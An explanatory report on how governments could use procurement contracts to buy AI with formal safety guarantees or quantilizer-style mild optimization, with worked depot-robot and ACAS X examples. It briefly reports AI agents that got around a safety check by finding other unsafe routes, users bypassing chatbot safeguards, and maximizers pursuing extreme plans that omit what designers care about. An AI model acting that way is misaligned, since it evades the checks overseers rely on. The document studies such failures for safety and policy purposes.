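# Public procurement as a way to require verified-safe AI at a higher price

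## Guaranteed-safe AI, mild optimization and how governments buy

Public procurement is the buying of goods, services and construction by governments and other public bodies. It differs from private buying mainly in its rules. Officials must follow a published procedure to choose a supplier and be able to explain afterwards the price they paid. Within those rules, a government can require more than the cheapest product offers. Governments have paid extra, for example, for computers that met a security standard.

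AI safety researchers have proposed two kinds of system that a government could also ask for. One comes with a mathematical guarantee that it stays within stated limits, and the other deliberately stops short of the best result it could find. A buyer should expect to give something up to get either one.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Developers mostly check AI systems by testing them, which can find faults but can't show that none were missed. Evaluators tested ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a system that could do serious damage.

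"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, which it calls "guaranteed safe". Three components together produce the guarantee. The world model describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to its actions. The safety specification states precisely what property the system must satisfy. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

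*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has to bring a package to its destination without hitting workers or other robots. Its world model might contain the floor plan, the robot's braking distance and how people move. Its specification is that the robot never collides with anything. The verifier works through the situations the robot can get into within the model. If none of them contains a collision, the result is a proof. If some do, the verifier may still show that the chance of a collision stays below, say, one in a million per shift.

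Without the world model, the verifier could only check how the robot's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that it brakes whenever a sensor reports an obstacle within two metres. Whether braking at two metres prevents injuries depends on the floor, the load and the worker. The definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate danger rather than underestimate it. People are hard to model, because nobody can accurately predict what a warehouse worker will do next. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model can list a set of things the worker might do, without predicting which one will happen. The verifier then has to show that the robot is safe under each of them.

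The guarantee reaches only as far as the world model does. In Delgrange's example, the robot trains mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe. Forklifts use it, though, and the model has never included them, so the robot can hit one even though the verifier made no mistake. (Delgrange's remedy is for the verifier to mark such little-visited routes as uncertified.)

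Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this dependence in a footnote. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a specification proved over $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With a one-in-10,000 chance of error per step, a proof that the robot never collides in 1,000 steps gives only about 90% assurance that it won't, and someone still has to estimate $\epsilon$. Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that checks for signs that the model is wrong while the system runs, with a simpler backup controller ready to take over.

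Guarantees also vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1, automated attempts to provoke failures at level 4, and an upper bound on the true probability of failure at level 9. They count only level 8 and above as strong. The term verified-safe AI is looser and covers any AI system sold with a checked guarantee of this kind, however narrow. A delivery robot with a proof covering only collisions would qualify, even if it sometimes delivered the wrong package.

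### Mild optimization and the quantilizer

The second proposal starts from a different worry, that an AI system's objective, usually a score it tries to raise, leaves out things its designers care about. This may do no harm if the system raises the score only a little, but a very capable system that raises it as far as possible may find an extreme plan that scores well and is terrible in every respect the score omits. Taylor (2016), in a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of a system told to make exactly 1,000 paperclips. It could still use every resource within reach to make sure that it had counted them correctly.

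Mild optimization means designing a system to find a good enough action rather than maximize its objective. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an online encyclopedia entry, gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink, does so, and stops.

Mild optimization is harder to define than it sounds. The obvious rule is to accept any plan that clears a threshold, which economists call satisficing, but this only rules out plans that are too weak, not ones that are too strong. Taylor gives the example of a system told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% chance of success. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which easily clears the threshold.

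Taylor's own suggestion is the quantilizer. It needs a trusted source of actions, which is a probability distribution over possible actions that the designers consider reasonably safe to draw from. For the warehouse robot, the source could be the routes that experienced human drivers choose, each weighted by how often they choose it. The quantilizer ranks these routes by its own objective, keeps the best fraction $q$ of them, and picks one at random in proportion to the original weights. At $q=1$, it imitates the drivers. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer restricted to routes that a driver might conceivably take.

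The random choice is what makes a bound possible. Since the quantilizer keeps a fraction $q$ of the source's probability and scales it up to a total of one, no action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the source. Now take any cost $c$ that is never negative. Multiplying each action's probability by its cost and adding up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{trusted source}}[c].$$

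This is attractive because it holds even if nobody knows what the harms are. It covers harms the designers forgot to write down, as long as the trusted source seldom causes them.

With $q=0.1$ the ceiling is ten times the source's expected cost. Suppose that one in every 10,000 trips by human drivers takes a route that wrecks £50,000 of stock, an average loss of £5 per trip, and that the robot's objective counts only speed. In the worst case, all the damaging routes are among the fastest tenth, so the robot picks one once in 1,000 trips, at an average loss of £50 per trip. A maximizer always takes the single fastest route, and if that route is damaging, it loses £50,000 on every trip. At $q=0.01$ the ceiling rises to 100 times the source's expected cost. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's original article, adds that no other way of choosing scores higher on the objective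 under the same ceiling.

Lowering $q$ therefore improves performance but raises the worst-case harm. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains this trade-off and describes two cases where the method stops being useful. If the drivers' routes are all about equally fast, departing from imitation gains nothing. If ordinary actions have huge hidden effects, good and bad, that cancel out on average, a quantilizer may keep the bad ones and lose the good ones, so only plain imitation has a guarantee in that case.

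The bound also covers only a single choice, so repetition can weaken it. When a robot quantilizes each of two choices separately and the harm comes from the combination, the ceiling rises to a factor of 100, and after six such choices it is a million. If harms add up from trip to trip, the factor stays at ten, but a designer would have to know in advance that they do. Taylor regards the choice of the trusted source as the main difficulty. A random draw from it has to be safe, and a random draw from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. Human driving records might meet both conditions for a warehouse, but it is hard to see where such a source would come from for a task that no human has done.

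### Two different costs

A buyer who chooses a safer AI system may face a purchase premium and a performance shortfall. The purchase premium is how much more a system with a guarantee costs than the cheapest system that does the same job. The performance shortfall is the value the buyer loses because the safer system performs less well. Suppose a public hospital service wants robots for its medicine depot and gets two offers. An ordinary system costs £1 million and moves 100 packages an hour, and a verified one costs £1.3 million and moves 90. The premium is £300,000, which appears on the invoice. The shortfall, which doesn't, is the value of moving ten more packages an hour over the life of the robots. It might be almost nothing in a quiet depot and more than the premium in a busy one.

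Guaranteed-safe AI is likely to cost more because its safety has to be proved. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, strong guarantees take a great deal of highly specialized labour even for fairly simple properties of ordinary software. In 2024 they forecast that the cost would fall with repetition, because developers can reuse a good specification and verification method across systems but have to pay for thorough testing again with each new one. Nobody had measured this at the time.

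The shortfall comes from caution. A verifier that has to allow for everything a worker might do will make the robot slow down near people who were never going to step in front of it. Some figures exist for software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other programs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which a safety check screened the actions of agents handling customer transactions. The check blocked 94% of the unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes to the same end. This loss is called the "verifier tax". The figures come from one study, which Dantas and colleagues call for others to replicate, so they are better evidence that the shortfall can be large than of how large it would be for a given buyer.

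With a quantilizer, the buyer mainly gives up performance rather than paying a higher price. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best tenth of actions does worse on average, by design, than a system that always takes the best one. The selection rule itself should add little to the price, but collecting and vetting a trusted source of actions could add more.

### How a public purchase works

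Procedures vary between countries, and small purchases skip some steps, but a large one goes roughly as follows. First, the people who run the medicine depot write down what they want the robots to do, and the hospital service finds the money. The safety requirement at this stage is usually a plain sentence, such as that the robots must not injure staff.

Officials then do market research to find out what suppliers can deliver before they commit to requiring it. They read product literature, meet firms and sometimes publish a request for information. For verified-safe AI, this step could show early whether a requirement is practical. If no supplier can meet it, no one will bid, and if only one can, that firm can charge almost whatever it wants.

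The solicitation is the public document that invites offers. It contains the requirements, the factors officials will use to judge the offers, and the proposed contract terms. A buyer who wanted a guarantee would have to state in the solicitation what the guarantee should cover, and either supply the world model and the specification or ask bidders to propose them. How precisely a contract can state the guaranteed property is a separate question.

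During evaluation, officials compare the offers on the factors that the solicitation announced. They generally cannot give credit for anything else, so a firm that submits an unrequested proof may get nothing for it. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. The evaluators would mainly have to judge whether the world model resembles the depot, which would require experts in forklifts as well as experts in logic.

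Government buyers commonly choose the winner by one of two methods. In a best-value tradeoff, the buyer may pay more for a better offer if it justifies the difference in price. Under lowest price technically acceptable, the cheapest offer that meets the minimum requirements wins. The £1.3 million robots could win under the first method, but they would lose to the £1 million robots under the second unless the solicitation had made the guarantee a minimum requirement. Procurement law also governs when an agency may use each method.

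Contract clauses turn the supplier's offer into obligations. They can require the supplier to hand over the proof and its assumptions, determine who pays after an accident, and set terms for updates. Updates matter more here than in most purchases because a proof applies only to the software version that the verifier examined, in the surroundings that the world model describes. A new software release or a new type of forklift can mean the proof no longer applies to the depot.

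Monitoring lasts as long as the contract. Officials inspect what arrives, accept or reject it, and can withhold payment or end the contract if the supplier falls short. With a guaranteed-safe system, they would also have to check that the assumptions behind the safety proof still hold. If a depot changes its layout, for example, the proof may still be valid only for the old layout.

### What is on the market in 2026

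Some verified components have withstood hard testing. The best known is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls what all the other software may do. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 programme thesis from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Nora Ammann describes a test of seL4 in a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Attackers working for the project tried at length to break into real systems that contained seL4 and other verified parts, including a helicopter with people on board, but the verified parts held. An AI system could run on seL4, but a proof about seL4 would not cover the AI's decisions. Ammann adds that the effort of proving has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system.

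Controllers for narrow jobs are the other thing for which a buyer can realistically require safety guarantees. Engineers have written world models by hand for controllers in aircraft and self-driving cars, where they know or can control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues describe writing safety specifications as routine in automated controller design. Examples include guarantees that a robot avoids collisions or that a drone stays inside a safe region.

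No one sells a general-purpose model with a guarantee of this kind. Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They examined 38 studies and found no system that gives a formal safety guarantee for a whole task. The first difficulty is writing the specification. When language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations kept the intended meaning, and a proof based on the wrong specification gives little assurance of safety. Monitors that check an agent's actions as it works are more developed. One cut unsafe actions by 65% in a study of household agents, but the guarantees such monitors give cover only single steps or short stretches.

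Something closer to a proof about a language model exists for a much smaller question. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes firm bounds on the probability that a model's response to one given prompt passes a fixed check, such as containing no private data. A language model writes its response one word or word-fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. BEAVER explores the tree of possible responses, starting with the most likely branch. The total probability of the finished responses that pass is a lower bound. Adding the probability of everything still unexplored gives an upper bound, and both bounds hold whenever the user stops the search.

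Wadhwa and colleagues ran it on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. This is progress, because they note that researchers generally consider sound verification of language models infeasible at that size. But the bounds apply only to text, with no world model to connect it to its consequences, and extending them from one prompt to many requires statistical sampling. The results also wouldn't help a supplier sell these models. For every task and model they tried, at least 42% of a set of adversarial contexts were risky, with 95% confidence.

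The British programme gives some idea of how far off the larger ambition is. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the programme's budget at £59 million. The programme originally aimed to show advanced AI doing useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, which is close to what a public buyer would want to see before writing a requirement. In November 2025 the agency dropped the part of the programme that was to develop specialized AI. David Dalrymple, who then ran the programme and was lead author of the 2024 definition, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that many of the abilities it needed would probably arrive anyway. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

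ARIA later cancelled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and moved its main effort to verification tools and cybersecurity. Early projects, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, continue to their scheduled end. These changes don't mean that the guarantees proved impossible, and Ammann expects AI to make proofs far cheaper to produce. Energy grids and medical devices are still hoped-for applications. For now, though, a government that wants a working precedent will find one sooner in secure software than in AI that runs a depot.

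Mild optimization is even further from the market. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry on an online forum where much of this work first appeared, calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The closest thing in everyday use may be a chess program that looks fewer moves ahead than it could, which Taylor mentions as a crude relative. Its makers limit it so that people will enjoy playing against it.

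## Three views on whether governments should buy verified safety

No supplier sells a general-purpose AI model with a formal safety guarantee, so people who write about public purchasing disagree about what governments should ask for in the meantime. Some want governments to demand guarantees and pay for them, so that a market develops. Others would accept test results and written safety arguments, which suppliers can already provide. A third group doubts that governments should use purchase contracts to set safety policy at all.

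No one seems to have argued in print that governments should require a formal guarantee for AI and pay more for it, or that they should buy mild optimizers. The nearest arguments come from a former US government scientist and from people who want the US military to buy formally verified software.

### Demanding guarantees and paying for them

One argument for buying guarantees is that a government could pay for the first one when no single buyer would. Suppose the world model, safety specification and proof for robots in a medicine depot cost £20 million to build, and other depots can reuse nearly all of this work. No single hospital would pay that much to avoid an occasional collision, so no supplier would offer the proof. A national health service with 200 depots could commit to buying for all of them, at £100,000 each, and private warehouses could buy the same product afterwards. These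 figures are invented, and the argument weakens if each depot needs much new modelling.

Jake Taylor (2026) comes closest to making this argument for AI, in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*. Taylor set up the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He calls federal purchasing "the fastest lever available" and wants a few programmes to try what he calls verified purchasing. Suppliers would deliver each system with evidence of which constraints they had checked, by what method and with what uncertainty. The evidence would refer to a public set of evaluations run by CAISI. His precedent is FIPS 140, a US standard that he credits with building a market for trustworthy cryptographic products.

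However, a supplier could meet these terms without a proof, by documenting a test's method and uncertainty range. Jake Taylor also doesn't discuss paying more. He now runs Axiomatic AI, which develops AI with "trusted outcomes" and would presumably gain from such a rule.

Other advocates do want governments to reward proof, but for military software rather than AI. In the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), an expert committee argues that a market is unlikely to deliver what it has no incentive to deliver. US defence contracts reward timely delivery and performance, but offer no measurable reward for assurance. Experts told the committee that security holes would have no perceptible effect on a defence contractor's market position. Amazon's cloud customers, by contrast, can pay more for stronger commitments on measures such as uptime, and Amazon can face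 large penalties if it misses them. The committee recommends that the Pentagon "strongly incentivize" developers of its most critical software components to use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software behaves as specified.

To show what proof can achieve, the National Academies committee describes an experiment on compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions for a processor. Researchers generated random test programs and compared how different compilers handled them. They found hundreds of bugs in mainstream compilers but only a handful in CompCert, whose core algorithms come with proofs, and all of those were in a part its developers had not verified. The committee also warns that writing the formal model can be as complicated as writing the code. A compiler has an unusually clear specification, so the experiment gives little evidence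 of how well proofs would work for a robot among people.

The Pentagon is working on how to put such demands into contracts. A Senate committee ordered it to produce a strategy for moving research on formal methods into ordinary military software. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, presented a draft with five assurance levels, each tied to something a contractor could deliver. The first level requires an automatically extracted description of the system's architecture. The third requires a certificate that the program is free of memory errors, which can corrupt or leak data. The fifth requires proofs of security against defined threats. A programme could start at a low level and move up where the need justified the cost.

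Shull, a Pentagon official, blames the slow adoption of formal methods partly on a shortage of experts and on policy that gives no clear incentive to use them. He also blames the belief that proofs are prohibitively expensive and slow, which he considers a misconception. But in May 2026 he was still asking industry how the government would describe a requirement for formal methods and how it would know whether the work had succeeded. A buyer of verified-safe AI would need answers to both questions.

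Supporters hope demands like these would spread. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) reports that the Pentagon buys more technology than any other part of the federal government, and that its contract requirements can become de facto rules outside the military. In Inside Cybersecurity's *Former ONCD official urges defense industrial base to integrate formal methods*, former White House cyber official Anjana Rajan advises defence suppliers to start on formal methods early, because those who do will be best placed to meet the Pentagon's expectations. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, wants public agencies to use their scale similarly, but to demand common performance benchmarks.

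### Asking for evidence short of proof

One argument for requiring tests and disclosures is that governments currently ask for so little that even basic evidence would be an improvement. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while only 5.3% dealt with transparency, 3.0% with cybersecurity and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. These percentages are a rough guide, because one well-written testing clause could matter more than 50 lines of boilerplate.

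Their main example is more persuasive. Michigan's unemployment agency bought an automated system that falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Kim and Kesari put its false-positive rate at 93% and found no meaningful terms in the contract on bias testing or independent audits. Checking a few hundred past cases by hand should reveal an error rate that high, without a world model or a verifier.

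Kim and Kesari advise states to adopt standard AI clauses based on a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Officials would review risky systems closely and let low-risk ones through quickly, as San José does. Suppliers would fill in a fact sheet covering training data, known limitations, bias audits and updates before each award or renewal. States would not renew a contract without a test, and contracts would be shorter than the seven-year average in one national dataset. States could do this under their existing purchasing powers. Better terms could also spread quickly, because more than four in five of the contracts in that dataset came through one shared purchasing platform.

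A safety case takes more work than a fact sheet. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the medicine depot, the main claim might be that the robots will injure a worker less than once in ten years. The supplier would break this into narrower claims, for example that a robot detects anyone within five metres, that it can stop within that distance, and that staff know how to shut it down. Each claim needs its own evidence, perhaps trial results for the first, a braking calculation for the second and training records for the third. An evaluator can then challenge a particular step, such as by asking whether the trials included people crouching behind shelves.

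Madalina Nicolai proposed safety cases for AI procurement in a prize-winning project for a 2024 course on AI governance. Public bodies are under pressure to deliver more services and turn to private suppliers, but Nicolai argues that US and British purchasing procedures have not caught up with the risks of AI. A safety case would make the developer answer the question, "How do you know that your system is safe enough?" One practical advantage, Nicolai argues, is that governments could ask for safety cases without changing their existing procurement frameworks.

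The National Academies committee recommends research on something similar for military software, called an assurance case. Developers would update the evidence whenever the software changed. An assurance case could also include partial proofs. For example, a supplier might prove that the braking software is correct and rely on trials for the camera. But the committee says that estimating the whole system's risk from different kinds of evidence still requires theoretical and practical advances. A buyer might therefore get a good argument for each part of the robot and still not know how likely the robot is to hurt someone.

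Proposals for the most capable models usually call for tests before release. In *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks the US government to make federal contracts depend on such tests. Developers would have to complete an evaluation based on government methods and get approval for release. The tests would cover at least cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The rules would apply only to developers that spend at least $100 million a year on computing power to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, exempting small firms. *How President Trump Can Ensure AI Serves Families and Communities*, published by the conservative news site The Daily Signal, also calls for ongoing safety testing as a condition of federal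 contracts.

Verification costs money, so CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, advises governments to match the amount of verification to the risk of the system. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, objects that current federal guidance lets suppliers evaluate themselves. Independent testers would be more credible, but Carson calls even government checks before release "necessary but insufficient" and also wants developers to report incidents.

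### Keeping safety policy out of purchase contracts

Suppliers worry about how special terms would affect the market for ordinary commercial products. Two trade associations raised this concern in August 2026 when they responded to a draft AI clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programmes for the US government.

Most contractors don't build the language models they use or supply, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). They depend on large developers that offer everyone the same terms and won't negotiate. A contractor that accepts a special government term can't pass it on to the developer, so it becomes liable for a promise that only the developer could keep. The Coalition adds that no current language model can guarantee truthful output in all circumstances.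 It wants the government either to ask for "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of absolute results, or to have GSA negotiate with the model developers itself and publish a list of those that contractors may use.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software firms, expects special terms to raise prices in two ways. Suppliers who don't know how the government will judge their product add a margin for the risk of losing the contract. Others don't bid, which leaves the work to a few large firms facing less competition. A typical member has fewer than ten developers and no compliance staff, so even one outside legal review can use up much of its profit on a contract.

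The Association also says that a commercial software supplier may make hundreds or thousands of changes a day, including automatic adjustments, and that reporting every change that could affect performance is technically infeasible. This is a serious difficulty for verified-safe AI because the supplier would have to keep the verified part separate and stable, or verify it again whenever it changed.

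Both associations represent firms that would bear the costs, and neither measured how much prices would rise. They were responding to a clause that mainly concerns data handling and political neutrality, so their comments are only indirect evidence about proofs. A formal specification might even help them in one respect, because the Coalition wants objective, testable criteria and the Association wants the government to describe its tests when it signs the contract. Resellers are a harder problem, because outsiders usually lack the access needed to verify a closed model.

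Some legal scholars think safety duties belong in general law. In the University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, Albert Sanchez-Graells responds to a 2023 British plan that left public bodies to buy AI responsibly without a dedicated regulator. He argues that public buyers lack the digital skills for this and have a conflict of interest, because they want the system running but must also protect the people it affects. AI's complexity makes it hard for them to write specific requirements, and they have no generally accepted measures for comparing offers. He wants an independent authority to certify standards before buyers use them and to license AI before public bodies deploy it. The authority could still require verified safety, but public buyers would no longer have to work out what that means.

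Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, objects that contracts bind only their signatories, who can rewrite them. In early 2026, OpenAI negotiated an agreement with the Pentagon in a few days, then announced new wording on domestic surveillance after a public backlash. Another Lawfare article argues that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president. Governments can also use their buying power to weaken safeguards. The digital rights group EFF criticized draft federal terms that would bar AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of a supplier's own policies.

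Tillipman's examples concern limits on what the government may do with AI. They apply less to a government that wants safety from a supplier, since it can refuse to pay or end the contract. Tillipman also recognizes how much pressure a large buyer can apply, warning in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that federal purchasing can impose a licensing requirement that the president's executive order on AI disclaims. The objection that a contract is easy to change still stands, and Carson accepts it for executive orders. He urges the president to work with Congress to put the testing regime into statute, because the next administration could easily reverse an order.

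### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Values account for some of these differences, but much of the dispute depends on questions that evidence could answer:

1. Can a contract state a safety guarantee precisely enough to enforce it? Shull is looking for a way to do this for ordinary software, and Sanchez-Graells doubts that public buyers can do it for AI.
2. Do procurement rules allow an agency to pay more for a safer product when a cheaper one would do the job?
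3. What do US agencies already ask of AI suppliers, and do they pay extra for it?
4. How large would the purchase premium be? Shull thinks that people overestimate the cost of proofs, while the trade associations expect special terms of any kind to be expensive.
5. When governments bought computers and software to security standards, did suppliers improve their products, or did they stay away?
6. Why do aircraft buyers pay for certified flight software? If they do so only because the law requires it, that would support those who prefer general safety rules to purchase terms.
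7. Does public demand change what private buyers get? If it doesn't, a government could pay for verified robots in all 200 depots and leave private warehouses as they were.

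## Whether a contract can specify a safety guarantee

A contract can state a safety guarantee if the buyer can say precisely what must not happen and describe the surroundings in which it must not happen. This is hard but feasible for a firewall, and probably for a robot in a well-controlled depot. No one yet knows how to do it for a general-purpose assistant.

### What a contracting officer would have to write

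The closest thing to a template comes from research funding. In May 2026 ARIA, the British research agency, offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs of its main properties. Ammann's call for proposals required applicants to state exactly which properties they would prove, which attacks they had considered, which form of the program the proof would cover, and what they would still have to assume. It excluded projects with "vague, inflated, or poorly scoped" claims.

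An officer buying robots for the medicine depot could adapt the example below. Its wording and numbers are invented, but a contract would need something under each heading.

| Term | Possible wording for the depot |
|---|---|
| Property | No robot touches a person while moving faster than 0.3 metres per second. |
| World model | The current floor plan, dry floors, loads up to 200 kg, people moving in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, and forklifts only in marked lanes. |
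| Tolerated failure | While the world model holds, each robot breaks the property with a probability of at most one in a million per shift. The world model fails in at most one robot-shift in 10,000. |
| Checking | A laboratory chosen by the buyer runs the proof through a public checker and confirms that it refers to the software on the robots. |
| Change | No update runs until the laboratory has checked a new proof. If the surroundings depart from the world model, the robots stop. |

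The property is narrower than the plain-language requirement it replaces, that robots must not injure staff. For example, a box that falls on someone's foot doesn't violate it. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from 0 to 7, and this one would be level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property that is fairly easy to formalize. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. A procurement officer could realistically ask for level 3 and list the known omissions, so that ordinary safety rules cover hazards such as falling boxes.

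World models have a similar scale, from 0 to 5. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is at level 1, while level 3 requires human experts to audit the whole model. One system can mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The contract should also specify who is responsible for each assumption, because the supplier can answer for the braking distance but only the hospital can keep forklifts in their lanes.

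The tolerated failure needs two numbers, because the proof holds only while the world model does. If $p$ is the proved bound per robot-shift and $\epsilon$ is the chance that the model fails, then over $N$ robot-shifts

$$P(\text{at least one violation}) \le N(p+\epsilon).$$

Twenty robots working three shifts a day make 21,900 robot-shifts a year. The proved part contributes a risk of about 2% a year. The model may also fail in about two robot-shifts a year, and the proof doesn't cover those, though most would probably pass without an accident. Most of the uncertainty is therefore in $\epsilon$, which the supplier can't prove and has to estimate from experience. Showing with 95% confidence that $\epsilon$ is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 robot-shifts without a model failure, or 16 months at this depot. Showing the one-in-a-million figure by testing alone would take about 137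 years.

Someone also has to decide whether a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to reflect society's view of risk, ideally after collective deliberation. A contracting officer has no obvious authority to settle this, so a safety regulator or a minister would probably have to set the number.

Checking a proof is mechanical. It is harder to establish that the proof applies to the product supplied, and Ammann notes that anyone who didn't produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it does. A cryptographic fingerprint of the installed software would help. So would stating which form of the program the proof covers, because a compiler can introduce faults into machine code that weren't in the source code. ARIA requires funded teams to publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect them, but a commercial supplier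 might refuse. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone confirm a claim without seeing the data behind it, may eventually offer a way around this, but Ammann expects that they will need further work.

The supplier should pay for a new proof if it updates the software, and the hospital should pay if it moves the shelves. Both may fail to notice other changes, such as a wetter floor or more hurried staff, so the contract should require a monitor that detects such departures from the world model and should specify how quickly it must react.

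### A worked example: ACAS X

ACAS X is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its version for drones, ACAS Xu, advises whether to turn when another aircraft comes near. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified flight hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate an early version of the table in under 3 megabytes.

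Each network receives the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the best score. Which of the 45 networks it uses depends on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) built a verifier, Reluplex, and used it to test ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 internal units that either pass on their input or output zero. If we know which units are active, the network reduces to a linear function, and standard methods can check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible combinations. Reluplex splits the problem by whether a unit is active only when it has to, so ruling out one case eliminates a vast number of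 combinations.

One of the properties concerns an intruder almost directly ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and flying towards the drone. The drone's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. Katz and colleagues proved that none of the networks they checked would give the advice "clear of conflict" in this situation. The proof covers every combination of inputs within those ranges, which no number of test flights could do.

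It is still a weak safety guarantee. At those speeds the two aircraft meet in less than a second, and the strongest turn the system can advise is three degrees per second. The proof shows that the networks don't classify this situation as safe, but not that their advice would have kept the drone out of it.

Some of the other checks failed, and others ran out of time. In one that failed, the two aircraft were well separated vertically and the network had already advised a weak left turn. It should then have continued that advice or declared the conflict over, but Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither.

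The proofs also covered only how a network's inputs related to its outputs at one moment. They did not model how the aircraft would move afterwards, how accurate the sensors were or how quickly the drone would respond. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle have made a proof invalid.

Later work dealt with several of these gaps. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) presented a method that was on average about 200 times faster on the same networks, which have since become a standard benchmark in an annual competition for verifiers. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues made a successor to Reluplex output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. This worked in almost all of their collision-avoidance tests and added little to the running time. A buyer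 would want such a proof because it removes the need to trust the supplier's verifier.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) took the more important step of modeling the flight as well as the network. It combined bounds on the network's advice with bounds on how the aircraft could move, and followed every possible encounter to its end. It proved that some networks inspired by ACAS X avoided collisions, but found potentially unsafe encounters when it allowed the aircraft to move more freely.

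In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) applied this kind of analysis to the original 45 networks. They found encounters that ended in a collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight. The networks were a research prototype, so this is not evidence about ACAS Xu as later standardized. But researchers had been proving properties of these networks for five years by then, and a buyer who had asked only for properties of that kind could have accepted a system that allowed collisions.

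A contract should therefore state the outcome the buyer wants. For a collision-avoidance system, it might require the aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet vertically in every encounter, as long as the intruder turns no faster than a stated rate, the sensor errors stay within stated limits and the drone responds within a stated time. These assumptions are part of the world model. The buyer can compare them with flight records and ask how relaxing one would change the guarantee.

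### Why mild optimization is harder to specify

A collision is visible, so an inspector can recognize a breach even without understanding the software. Mild optimization concerns how a system chooses its actions, and very different methods can produce the same action. A robot that takes the fastest corridor may be a maximizer that selected it or a quantilizer that happened to draw it. A contract could try to specify the method in at least three ways.

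The buyer could specify a value of $q$ and a trusted source of actions. For the depot, the source might be last year's routes by human drivers, with $q$ set at 0.1. Under the quantilizer bound, the robot may then take no route more than ten times as often as the drivers did, which an auditor can check. Suppose drivers took a risky shortcut on one trip in 10,000. The robot would be allowed an average of at most ten such trips in 10,000, and one that broke the limit by a factor of two would make about 20, so an auditor would need roughly 10,000 comparable trips to make a good case against it. Inspecting the software is quicker. The selection rule is a short program that a supplier could formally verify, and if the system records its random numbers, an auditor can replay individual choices.

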